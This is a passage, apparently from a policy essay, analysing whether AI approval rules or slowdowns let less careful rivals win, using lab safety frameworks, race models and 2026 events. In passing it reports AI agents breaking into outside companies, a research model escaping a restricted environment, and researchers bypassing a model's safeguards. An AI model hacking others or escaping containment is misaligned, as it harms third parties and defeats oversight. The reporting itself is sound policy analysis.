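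American developers have at least promised to follow one another's caution. On 11 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and committed his company to giving outside evaluators internal access. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed that the industry should slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). These are only promises, and giving evaluators access may not delay either company. Still, they are evidence against the assumption that rivals will always take advantage of a company's caution.

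### Can a short lead bring a lasting prize?

The premise that leads are short is the easiest to support. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in December, so a few months of approvals could use up that lead. Abiri agrees that leads are short, but he argues that this makes them not worth giving up safety rules for. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

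His reply exposes a tension in the argument, which assumes both that a delay can destroy a lead and that the leader gains something lasting. If a follower always takes three months to copy the leader, a developer that loses three months to approvals gives up three months of having the best model. That loss is permanent only if something happens in those months that the follower cannot later copy or undo.

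In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win the AI race. One is to publish the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and the other is to be first to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Leavy thinks Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both and calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". The plan would require inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, which is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and modify it.

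Leavy's main evidence on the open-weight contest is that Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, was downloaded three billion times in six months. He believes this gives China great leverage in developing countries. The figure shows wide interest, but it doesn't count users, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. To show a lasting advantage, he would need evidence that users would find it hard to switch to a better American model. China also gained this lead while American developers were free to publish open-weight models, so an approval rule did not cause it. Washington plans to exempt such models from its review, but a rule that covered them could make America's position worse.

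In its testimony, CoreWeave expects the leading country to gain two other lasting benefits, a disproportionate share of AI's economic gains and AI standards that reflect its values. It cites a forecast that AI will add a cumulative $20 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that figure is a global total. To support the economic claim, CoreWeave would also need evidence of how much of that total goes to whoever has the best model rather than to the companies and countries that use AI well.

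President Trump stated the premise simply in Doonbeg, Ireland, on 13 September 2026. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", though he didn't specify what they would win.

That omission is Stefan Bauschard's main complaint about the race. Bauschard asks "Lead in what?" and lists a dozen possible answers, including scientific discovery, robotics, cyber defense, manufacturing and consumer adoption. Different countries could lead in different areas. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has more AI at work in factories, vehicles and hospitals. Someone who already believes AI will decide everything can reply that a good enough model would soon improve the other areas. Bauschard answers that an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and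 alliances irrelevant might not stay under American control either.

At the hearing where Altman testified, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that a country "can win a lap but lose the race" unless it combines all the necessary ingredients, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells several of those ingredients, but the point is sound, and it suggests that delaying one model by a few weeks would be less decisive.

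The two premises fit together best if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that a small lead grows. A developer that reached that stage three months early might never lose its lead, and Abiri's evidence from slower years would be a bad guide. People who expect this have good reason to fear a delay just before that stage, but they also have the most reason to want the system checked, since nobody could count on correcting it later.

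### Is a less careful leader worse for everyone?

People who hold this premise must show that the likely winner is less careful, and that this difference would do more harm than the approval rule would have prevented. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, stated the conclusion without making that comparison when he said that a Chinese victory would be "catastrophic" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

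Amodei fears that China would use a lead in AI for military domination. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he also argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will risk losing control of AI, a danger he says American companies are carefully preventing.

Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools when he discusses China. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei also mentions the danger of losing control in China. The objection is more convincing when applied to the United States. If nobody can reliably control such a system, it is dangerous even if the United States builds it first, and a review that catches the problem could matter more than being first.

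A careless leader may also harm itself before it harms its rivals. OpenAI had a mild case of this in the summer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company paused again in September after a research model escaped from a restricted environment. A developer that skips a two-week review and then has to stop work for two weeks gains no time.

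The strength of this reply depends on the size of the failure. The agents' victims were outside companies, and OpenAI remained among the leading developers. A small failure may not slow the careless developer down. A very large one, such as help with a lethal pathogen, would also endanger the careful developer's staff and customers. The reply works best for failures in between, which force a developer to stop but leave others unharmed.

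### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The largest American developers have written parts of this argument into their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version of April 2025, covers a case in which another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own safeguards for that type of danger, on three conditions:

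- OpenAI judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, since issued for regulators in California and Europe, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's approach.

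Many argue that strict safeguards on one model protect nobody if an attacker can get the same help from another. How true this is depends on how weak the other model's safeguards are. Suppose an attacker tries two equally capable models and needs help from only one. If the models block requests independently, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (one model's blocking rate × the other's).

| Rival's model blocks | Attacker succeeds if the careful developer blocks 99% | If it blocks 90% |
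|---|---|---|
| 10% of attempts | 90.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 19% |

If a careful developer relaxes its safeguards, the attacker's chances barely change when the rival blocks almost nothing, but they nearly double when the rival blocks 90%. OpenAI's first condition should prevent it from relaxing its safeguards in the second case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

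The reasoning is much weaker for a system that acts dangerously on its own, because each such system adds its own risk to that of the others. If a rival's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the careful developer's has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6%. If the careful developer lets its own risk rise to 5%, the total is nearly 10%. OpenAI's clause still covers AI self-improvement, one of the categories of danger OpenAI tracks.

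When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This less noticed part of the framework may matter more in practice, because a rival's carelessness can influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or meeting its three conditions, which include a public announcement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains similar reasoning. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers its own release likely to add little risk. Google does not list this factor for the dangers of misaligned models or automated AI research, which fits the difference between the two calculations above. Google also states that some protections will be effective for society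 only if all relevant organizations provide similar ones.

Anthropic changed its policy more sharply. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to delay training or release until its safeguards caught up with its models, arguing that falling behind would itself be bad for safety, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

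thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described this as basically giving up on hard commitments, while crediting the company for admitting it. The old promise was never absolute, however. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions had warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

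Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy therefore shows that a leading developer believes the outpacing argument or finds it useful, but not that any developer has been outpaced.

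Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful rival, which is the case that worries people. In other circumstances, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

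These promises may soon apply. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly contributed substantially to doubling the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which puts the company near the second threshold, though researchers disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

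Independent keyholders would take some of these judgments away from the developer. OpenAI could still argue that a rival's release justified weaker safeguards, but it would have to persuade people who do not profit from its sales. If the rival really was about to win a dangerous race, the same requirement would delay OpenAI when it had the least time to spare.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

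Someone who believes only that it is futile for a developer or country to slow down alone should look for a rule that also binds its rivals. People who think nobody should slow down would oppose that rule too, but they need a further argument that the dangers are small or that delay would not reduce them.

Trump makes that further argument. At Doonbeg he conceded that guardrails were possible, but said the people asking for them were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that only China was happy about the opposition to AI, according to Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. He also boasted of the government's "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and said his administration had already stopped Amodei, among others,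 from doing harm. He therefore objects to a general slowdown and to anyone else having control, but he seems quite comfortable with control by one powerful party.

Many leaders and employees of AI companies argue only that a developer that slows down alone would be outpaced. The Pacing the Frontier petition, which more than 1,200 employees signed, says no single company can slow down because of "intense competitive pressure", and asks Washington to help slow everyone. Altman says that pacing AI as models become more capable is "in everyone's interest". One signatory, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to accept catastrophic risks, which makes the outpacing argument itself a source of danger. Anthropic, which abandoned its own promise to pause, recommends in its policy that third parties decide whether the safety arguments of all leading developers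 are good enough, which is close to multi-party approval.

This position can also be convenient, because a company that promises to slow down if everyone else does may never have to, and it gives up nothing while rivals or governments refuse. A company gives better evidence of sincerity if it supports a specific rule that would bind it, or accepts some delay before anyone else does.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research meets the second test. It also suggests that the claim "no one can slow down alone" holds only for long delays. In the earlier example, approval from any three of five keyholders would usually fit within the 14 days that Anthropic already accepts on its own. Approval from all five would usually take longer, and in that case Anthropic would probably want its competitors to wait too.

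## How do rivals behave when one competitor is slower and safer?

In most mathematical models of an AI race, one competitor's caution does not by itself make its rivals careful. Rivals tend to be careful if they are far behind, if they don't much mind losing, or if they expect others to do the same in return. A hostile rival close behind is more likely to neglect safety.

In the earlier timing calculations, rivals' speed was fixed. In a race model, every competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed, knowing that the others face the same choice. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

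### Ability, safety and hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

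A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the team's hostility toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below s − Δ. If the follower holds back, the leader wins and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the hostility between the teams. Holding back is at least as good for the follower when es ≤ Δ. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and hostility of 0.6, the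 leader's AI is 50% safe. Doubling the lead makes it completely safe.

The leader always wins this race. A close follower costs it safety, because it cuts precautions to stay in front.

The equilibrium changes if each team knows only its own ability, or doesn't know any team's ability. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ is 2. At that value, the largest possible difference in ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

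| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. But extra teams can make it safer when teams know only their own ability and µ is large, because only weak teams then take risks and a large field is less likely to have a weak winner. With µ at 4 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

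Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. Under approval rules, keyholders who publish detailed test results add to this risk by showing rivals how close the race is. Public benchmarks already reveal much of this, though, so the extra danger is probably small. The model also leaves out that rivals need information to check whether others are keeping a safety agreement.

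### Adding an approval delay

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include an approval delay, but one is easy to add. The following numbers are illustrative, not a published result. Suppose that complete precautions take a year longer than none, the leader is six months ahead, hostility is 0.8 and both teams know all this. Without an approval rule, the leader's AI is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% safe.

Now only the leader needs approval, and it can do no useful work while it waits. Each day of waiting shortens its effective lead by a day, so it has to drop more precautions to stay ahead of the follower. The waits below come from the earlier example with five keyholders.

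| Rule | Wait | Leader's safety before the review | Disasters the review must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0 days | 62.5% | – |
| Any 3 of 5, in parallel | 8 days | 60% | 7% |
| All 5, in parallel | 23 days | 55% | 17% |
| All 5, in sequence | 50 days | 45% | 31% |

If all five keyholders review in parallel, the leader's chance of causing a disaster rises from 37.5% to about 45%. The review has to prevent about one in six of those disasters to bring the risk back to 37.5%. Competent testers should be able to do that for faults they know how to look for, but perhaps not for a model that hides what it can do. If the leader could use the wait for precautions it was going to take anyway, the review would add no delay.

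The result is much worse if the keyholders also insist on a fixed level of precautions. To stay in front, the leader then needs a lead of at least

hostility × required safety + approval delay.

If the keyholders require 90% safety and take 23 days, the leader must be more than nine months ahead to win. It is only six months ahead, so the follower wins with an AI that is 46% safe. The strict rule therefore produces a more dangerous winner than having no rule would. This is the outpacing argument, and it depends on the follower being free of the rule, fairly hostile and close enough to overtake.

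### When careful behavior spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that teams copy whoever is doing better, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams work out their best choice in advance. The main simulations in *To regulate or not* use 100 teams that race in pairs over many rounds. A safe team pays for safety each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1. As in the related model described earlier, teams share a small income each round and race for a large final prize, which they split equally in a tie. A team that ignores safety throughout has a probability p of losing everything to a setback.

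With a prize of 100 and s at 1.5, an unsafe team's winnings are multiplied by 1.5 because it finishes sooner and so earns more per round.

| Risk of a setback | Both safe, each gets | Both unsafe, each gets | Unsafe team facing a safe one | Safe team facing an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At 60% risk, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones, but either of them could gain by switching. In general, the teams are better off if everyone is safe when

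p > 1 − 1/s,

or 33% in this example. Safe behavior spreads by copying only when a safe team does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. It gets 50 or 0, and an unsafe team gets 150(1 − p) or 75(1 − p), so the condition is

p > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all prefer a safe race but drift into an unsafe one.

The last column matters most to a developer thinking of slowing down alone. Even at 90% risk, a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing, and would have done slightly better by also being unsafe. Safe behavior spreads at that level of risk because safe teams often meet each other. Retaliation doesn't help much either. Han and colleagues tested a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. In a short race it changed neither threshold, because a rival that starts unsafe is already ahead. With more than two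 teams, the dilemma arises in even more cases, since a single unsafe team can beat all the others.

Safe strategies do better when the prize is far away, because income from each round then matters more than the prize. They take over at levels of risk where they would lose a short race. Unsafe teams lose a round's income if they are caught, and in a long race the chance of catching them affects behavior more than their speed does. AI companies with large current sales and no agreed finish line may be closer to a long race, at least while they don't think a decisive breakthrough is near.

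An approval delay that recurs with each new AI model would increase s in this model. For example, if careless developers are 1.2 times as fast as careful ones and approvals slow the careful ones by a fifth, the speed ratio rises to 1.5. The risk needed for caution to spread then rises from 72% to 78%. This increase is modest because careless developers were already winning in nearly all cases.

### Punishments, rewards and pledges

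*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can punish a rival for an unsafe move by slowing it down, though this also slows them somewhat. In practice, they might report the rival to the authorities or refuse to work with it. In the model, punishment reduces unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone, and it can do so even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it is severe enough to stop both teams, safe behavior spreads throughout the zone, because an unsafe team no longer gets the prize.

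The same punishment can do harm if the risk is low. At a 20% risk, two unsafe teams get 60 each and two safe teams get 50 each. A punishment that sets the punisher back a little and its target a lot still pushes teams towards safety, which leaves them all with less. In this model, punishment becomes over-regulation when the risk is below 1 − 1/s and the penalty is strong enough to change what teams do.

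That definition counts only the racers' winnings. Two unsafe teams at 20% risk have 0.4 setbacks per race on average, and together they gain 20 more than two safe teams. If each setback caused outsiders a loss of 50, half the prize, those losses would cancel the gain. For AI systems that could help someone attack a hospital, the range in which punishment is excessive is therefore smaller than the formula implies, and may not exist.

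Safe teams can also reward each other by speeding each other up. If a reward adds 1 to the receiver's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, teams that give rewards can displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 67%, instead of 78%. Rewards don't discourage risk-taking where it benefits the racers, so they are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. But they are usually weaker than punishment in the dilemma zone, and they invite free-riding, since a team does best by accepting rewards without giving any. A regulator could avoid that problem by providing the rewards itself, such as quicker reviews for developers with good safety records.

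Pledges are a way to punish carelessness without first estimating the risk. In the study of voluntary commitments cited earlier, Han and colleagues let two teams agree to be safe before the race starts. Only a team that signs and then cheats is punished, so a team that openly refuses can be as reckless as it likes. Teams that are willing to sign play unsafe if the other side won't sign. When the risk is low, teams that openly refuse to pledge and play unsafe dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that keep their pledge and punish cheats dominate. At higher risk, most teams play safe without any pledge.

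The pledge works because a team gives up speed only when its rival does too. A developer that accepts an approval rule on its own slows down even if its rival does not. The results also depend on strong penalties, because some teams sign and then cheat when penalties are weak. An outside institution can impose the penalties, but it has to be able to slow a cheating team during the race, which a fine two years later would not do.

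### An experiment with 338 people

Few experiments have tested how people behave in a race where safety slows them down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw what the other had chosen. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

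Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. But unsafe players who won the race, or tied for first, risked a setback that took away everything they had earned in it. A winner who was always unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who was unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

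The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players were unsafe 64% of the time. Lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of players in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play between the groups is not statistically significant in the regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits.

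The paper's main claims come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing those results. In a simple regression, players' odds of being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, roughly the difference between being unsafe 45% and 66% of the time. Some of this may be because certain pairs were reckless throughout. In a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe play were only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

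The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were ahead tended to be slightly more reckless than those who were behind. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that players respond to a rival's carelessness with their own than that trailing makes them careless.

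The payoffs also gave players an unusually strong reason to make one unsafe move, because a lead of half a step won everything, as it would in few real markets. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race is enough to win by that margin. At a maximum risk of 60%, that move carries a risk of under 7% and earns the player about 103 points on average, compared with 59 if both stay safe.

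An unsafe move also put only the player who made it at risk, so players had no reason to hold back for other people's sake. The loser faced no risk, and when the maximum risk was 90%, deliberately staying behind could be better than winning. A real disaster would also harm the slower developer. No player had to move slowly, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a rival who is required to be cautious and cannot retaliate.

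### Does slowing the leader make the follower more reckless?

Newer models of races between states and companies give different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about who causes the disaster and how much the follower wants to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows at random. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a powerful version now, or use a weaker version that it understands well. A disaster harms both states.

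If hostility is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up. Slowing the leader then increases the danger, because it brings the follower close enough to compete. If hostility is high and the follower is capable, the follower is already cutting corners on safety because it can't win any other way. Letting it catch up then reduces the danger, because it can win without taking those risks. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race, where a runner far behind gives up but one slightly closer might win by taking a shortcut.

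By that reasoning, the effect of American approval rules on Chinese developers depends on whether Beijing sees an American lead as a disappointment or a catastrophe. The three-month gap between American and Chinese public models suggests that China is a capable follower. If Beijing is also very hostile to an American victory, slowing American developers might make the race less intense, but the United States would lose the advantage it was trying to protect.

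Fear that the other side will move first also pushes rivals to speed up. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that investors normally wait when uncertainty is great, yet the United States and China are accelerating. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side acts early so that the other can't act first. A leader's pause does little to calm such a rival unless the rival is confident that the pause will last.

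Companies may respond better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026). This is the most encouraging result for a company that accepts an approval rule, because outside keyholders make its commitment much harder to abandon than a published promise.

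A rough calculation with the earlier patent-race formula shows that slowing one competitor can either strengthen or weaken its rival's incentive to hurry. If the leader works twice as fast as the follower, a 10% increase in speed raises the follower's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points. That gain rises to 2.4 points if approvals slow the leader to the follower's pace, but falls to 1.5 points if they slow the leader to a quarter of that pace. Competitors gain most from extra speed when they are level. Slowing one of two equal competitors therefore weakens the incentive to hurry, while slowing a clear leader strengthens it until the two are level.

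*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the paper, each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make its product stronger. If any competitor loosens them past an unknown point, a catastrophe harms everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the most reckless competitor. A more careful one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it gains by loosening its restrictions until they match the others'. Whether a given level of restraint can last depends on the competitor that most wants to win, and an approval rule that binds only someone else does not affect this.

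Polborn also finds that two competitors are the worst case, while Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually add danger. In Polborn's model, a small gain in strength is less likely to decide the winner in a crowded field. The two-competitor finding holds when winning is worth little compared with avoiding catastrophe, but by Polborn's formula, five competitors feel more pressure than two once winning is worth more than three times the loss from a catastrophe. Almost nobody would value winning that highly if the catastrophe were human extinction, but a company might if it were a milder disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who include Polborn, agree with Armstrong's team, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that, in a crowded enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect success to do them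 more harm than good.

Information about rivals matters in these newer models too. Fernández Domingos and Han cite *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, as another in which competition can lead states to deploy risky technology or invest too little in safety. A leader can also bargain for a rival's restraint, as in *The IAEA Solution*, where the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, such a bargain can prevent a race only when the gap between leader and follower is of certain sizes.

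Better safety research doesn't always reduce risk, because it can tempt states to use more powerful versions of an AI system. Suppose a state uses a weak version with a 2% risk of disaster and rejects a strong one with a 10% risk. If research then halves both risks, the state may accept the strong version, which raises the risk it runs from 2% to 5%. Stafford and colleagues find that beyond a certain point, further safety improvements do reduce the risk. Keyholders could prevent this increase by approving each version separately.

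### Repeated releases, copying and mistakes

Most of these models cover a single race, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months. A company that loses one round can win the next, so its rivals gain less from overtaking it, and it has time to reward or punish their behavior. Retaliation fails in Han and colleagues' short race mainly because the first unsafe move decides who wins a single large prize. If each release brings a separate, modest prize, a developer that responds in kind to its rivals' caution or carelessness has a better chance of keeping them careful.

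These race models also leave out technical copying. Han's teams copy each other's strategies, but no team learns to build better AI by studying the leader's product. If half of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, a 23-day delay shortens the lead by only about 11 days. In the illustration based on Armstrong's model, the leader's safety before the review would fall from 62.5% to 59%, instead of to 55%, and the review would need to prevent about 9% of disasters to make up for that drop.

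In these models, a disaster is also final, so a developer can't take a faulty system offline for a week, patch it and redeploy it. The models therefore don't cover the approval of corrections.

Finally, nearly every model assumes that competitors know how much risk they are taking and choose it. OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July, described earlier, was a mistake, and less hostility or a smaller prize would probably not have prevented it.

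## What happened when approval or a halt held products back?

In the summer of 2026 the US government held back the release of models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI then paused its own research twice and shelved a new model weeks before launch. In mid-November the two companies still had the two highest-ranked models on the market. Over the much longer history of drug regulation, approval delays did patients considerable harm but seldom led to a rival taking over the market.

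### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

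Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and David Sacks, a prominent Trump ally, said the company had "refused to fix" the flaw.

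Events then moved quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, launches GLM-5.2 |
| 15 June | Anthropic meets Commerce officials; more than 100 security experts have asked for a reversal |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, files the first lawsuit against the order |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again |
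| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the partial return on 26 June in another letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards for releases. Four days later he announced on X that the models no longer needed a license, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

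During those 18 days Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Of the corrections made in 2026, this one came closest to having to wait for outside approval. Nobody has published how the time was split between building the classifier and persuading officials to accept it, so the approval delay could be anything from a few days to most of the 18.

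Fable also came back from the shutdown slightly worse for ordinary users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also took on obligations that continue after the shutdown, promising the government expanded pre-release access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power.

Nobody knew at the time that the outage would last only 18 days. On 18 June the forecasting company FutureSearch put the most likely return around 22 July, with an 80% range that ran to the end of January 2027. A customer choosing a supplier that week therefore had to allow for an outage of more than seven months. A published deadline would have removed much of that risk, even if the review had taken as long. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the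 government had no standard process for checking the evidence or choosing a proportionate remedy, even if its technical case was sound.

### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious loss. It rose from $4.7 billion in January to March 2026 to $11.6 billion in April to June, a period that included the whole shutdown. Anthropic also made its first operating profit that quarter, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

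Anthropic's growth did slow after the shutdown. Revenue rose 47% to $17 billion in the third quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company also returned to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. It estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Neither explanation involves the shutdown. But any customers who lost confidence in June and signed with a competitor in August would also have slowed growth that quarter, so the accounts cannot rule out some lasting damage.

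The direct loss can be roughly estimated. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, found that Fable 5 made up 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in its first month back. If it would have had the same share in June, when Anthropic was earning roughly $150 million a day, Fable would have brought in about $300 million over 18 days, or under 3% of the quarter's revenue. The real loss was probably smaller, since many users would have switched to Anthropic's Opus models instead of leaving. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter, so a loss of that size is almost impossible to see.

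Ramp's customer figures support the same conclusion. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 42.4% of American businesses paid Anthropic in June, the month of the shutdown, up 1.4 percentage points, while OpenAI slipped 0.1 points to 39.5%. Anthropic rose to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August, and OpenAI was at 39.7% in July. Fable itself sold less well than Ramp expected. In July it brought in about three-quarters as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes this to Fable's price, which was about twice as high.

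Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, gave a less favorable account, reporting in late August that OpenAI had been gaining ground in business spending. Both accounts can be true, because Ramp's adoption figures count a business as a customer whether it spends $20 or $2 million, so a company could move half its budget to OpenAI without changing them. Fable may also have lost the early weeks in which curious customers try a new model, but its price is enough to explain slow sales.

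### Did rivals benefit?

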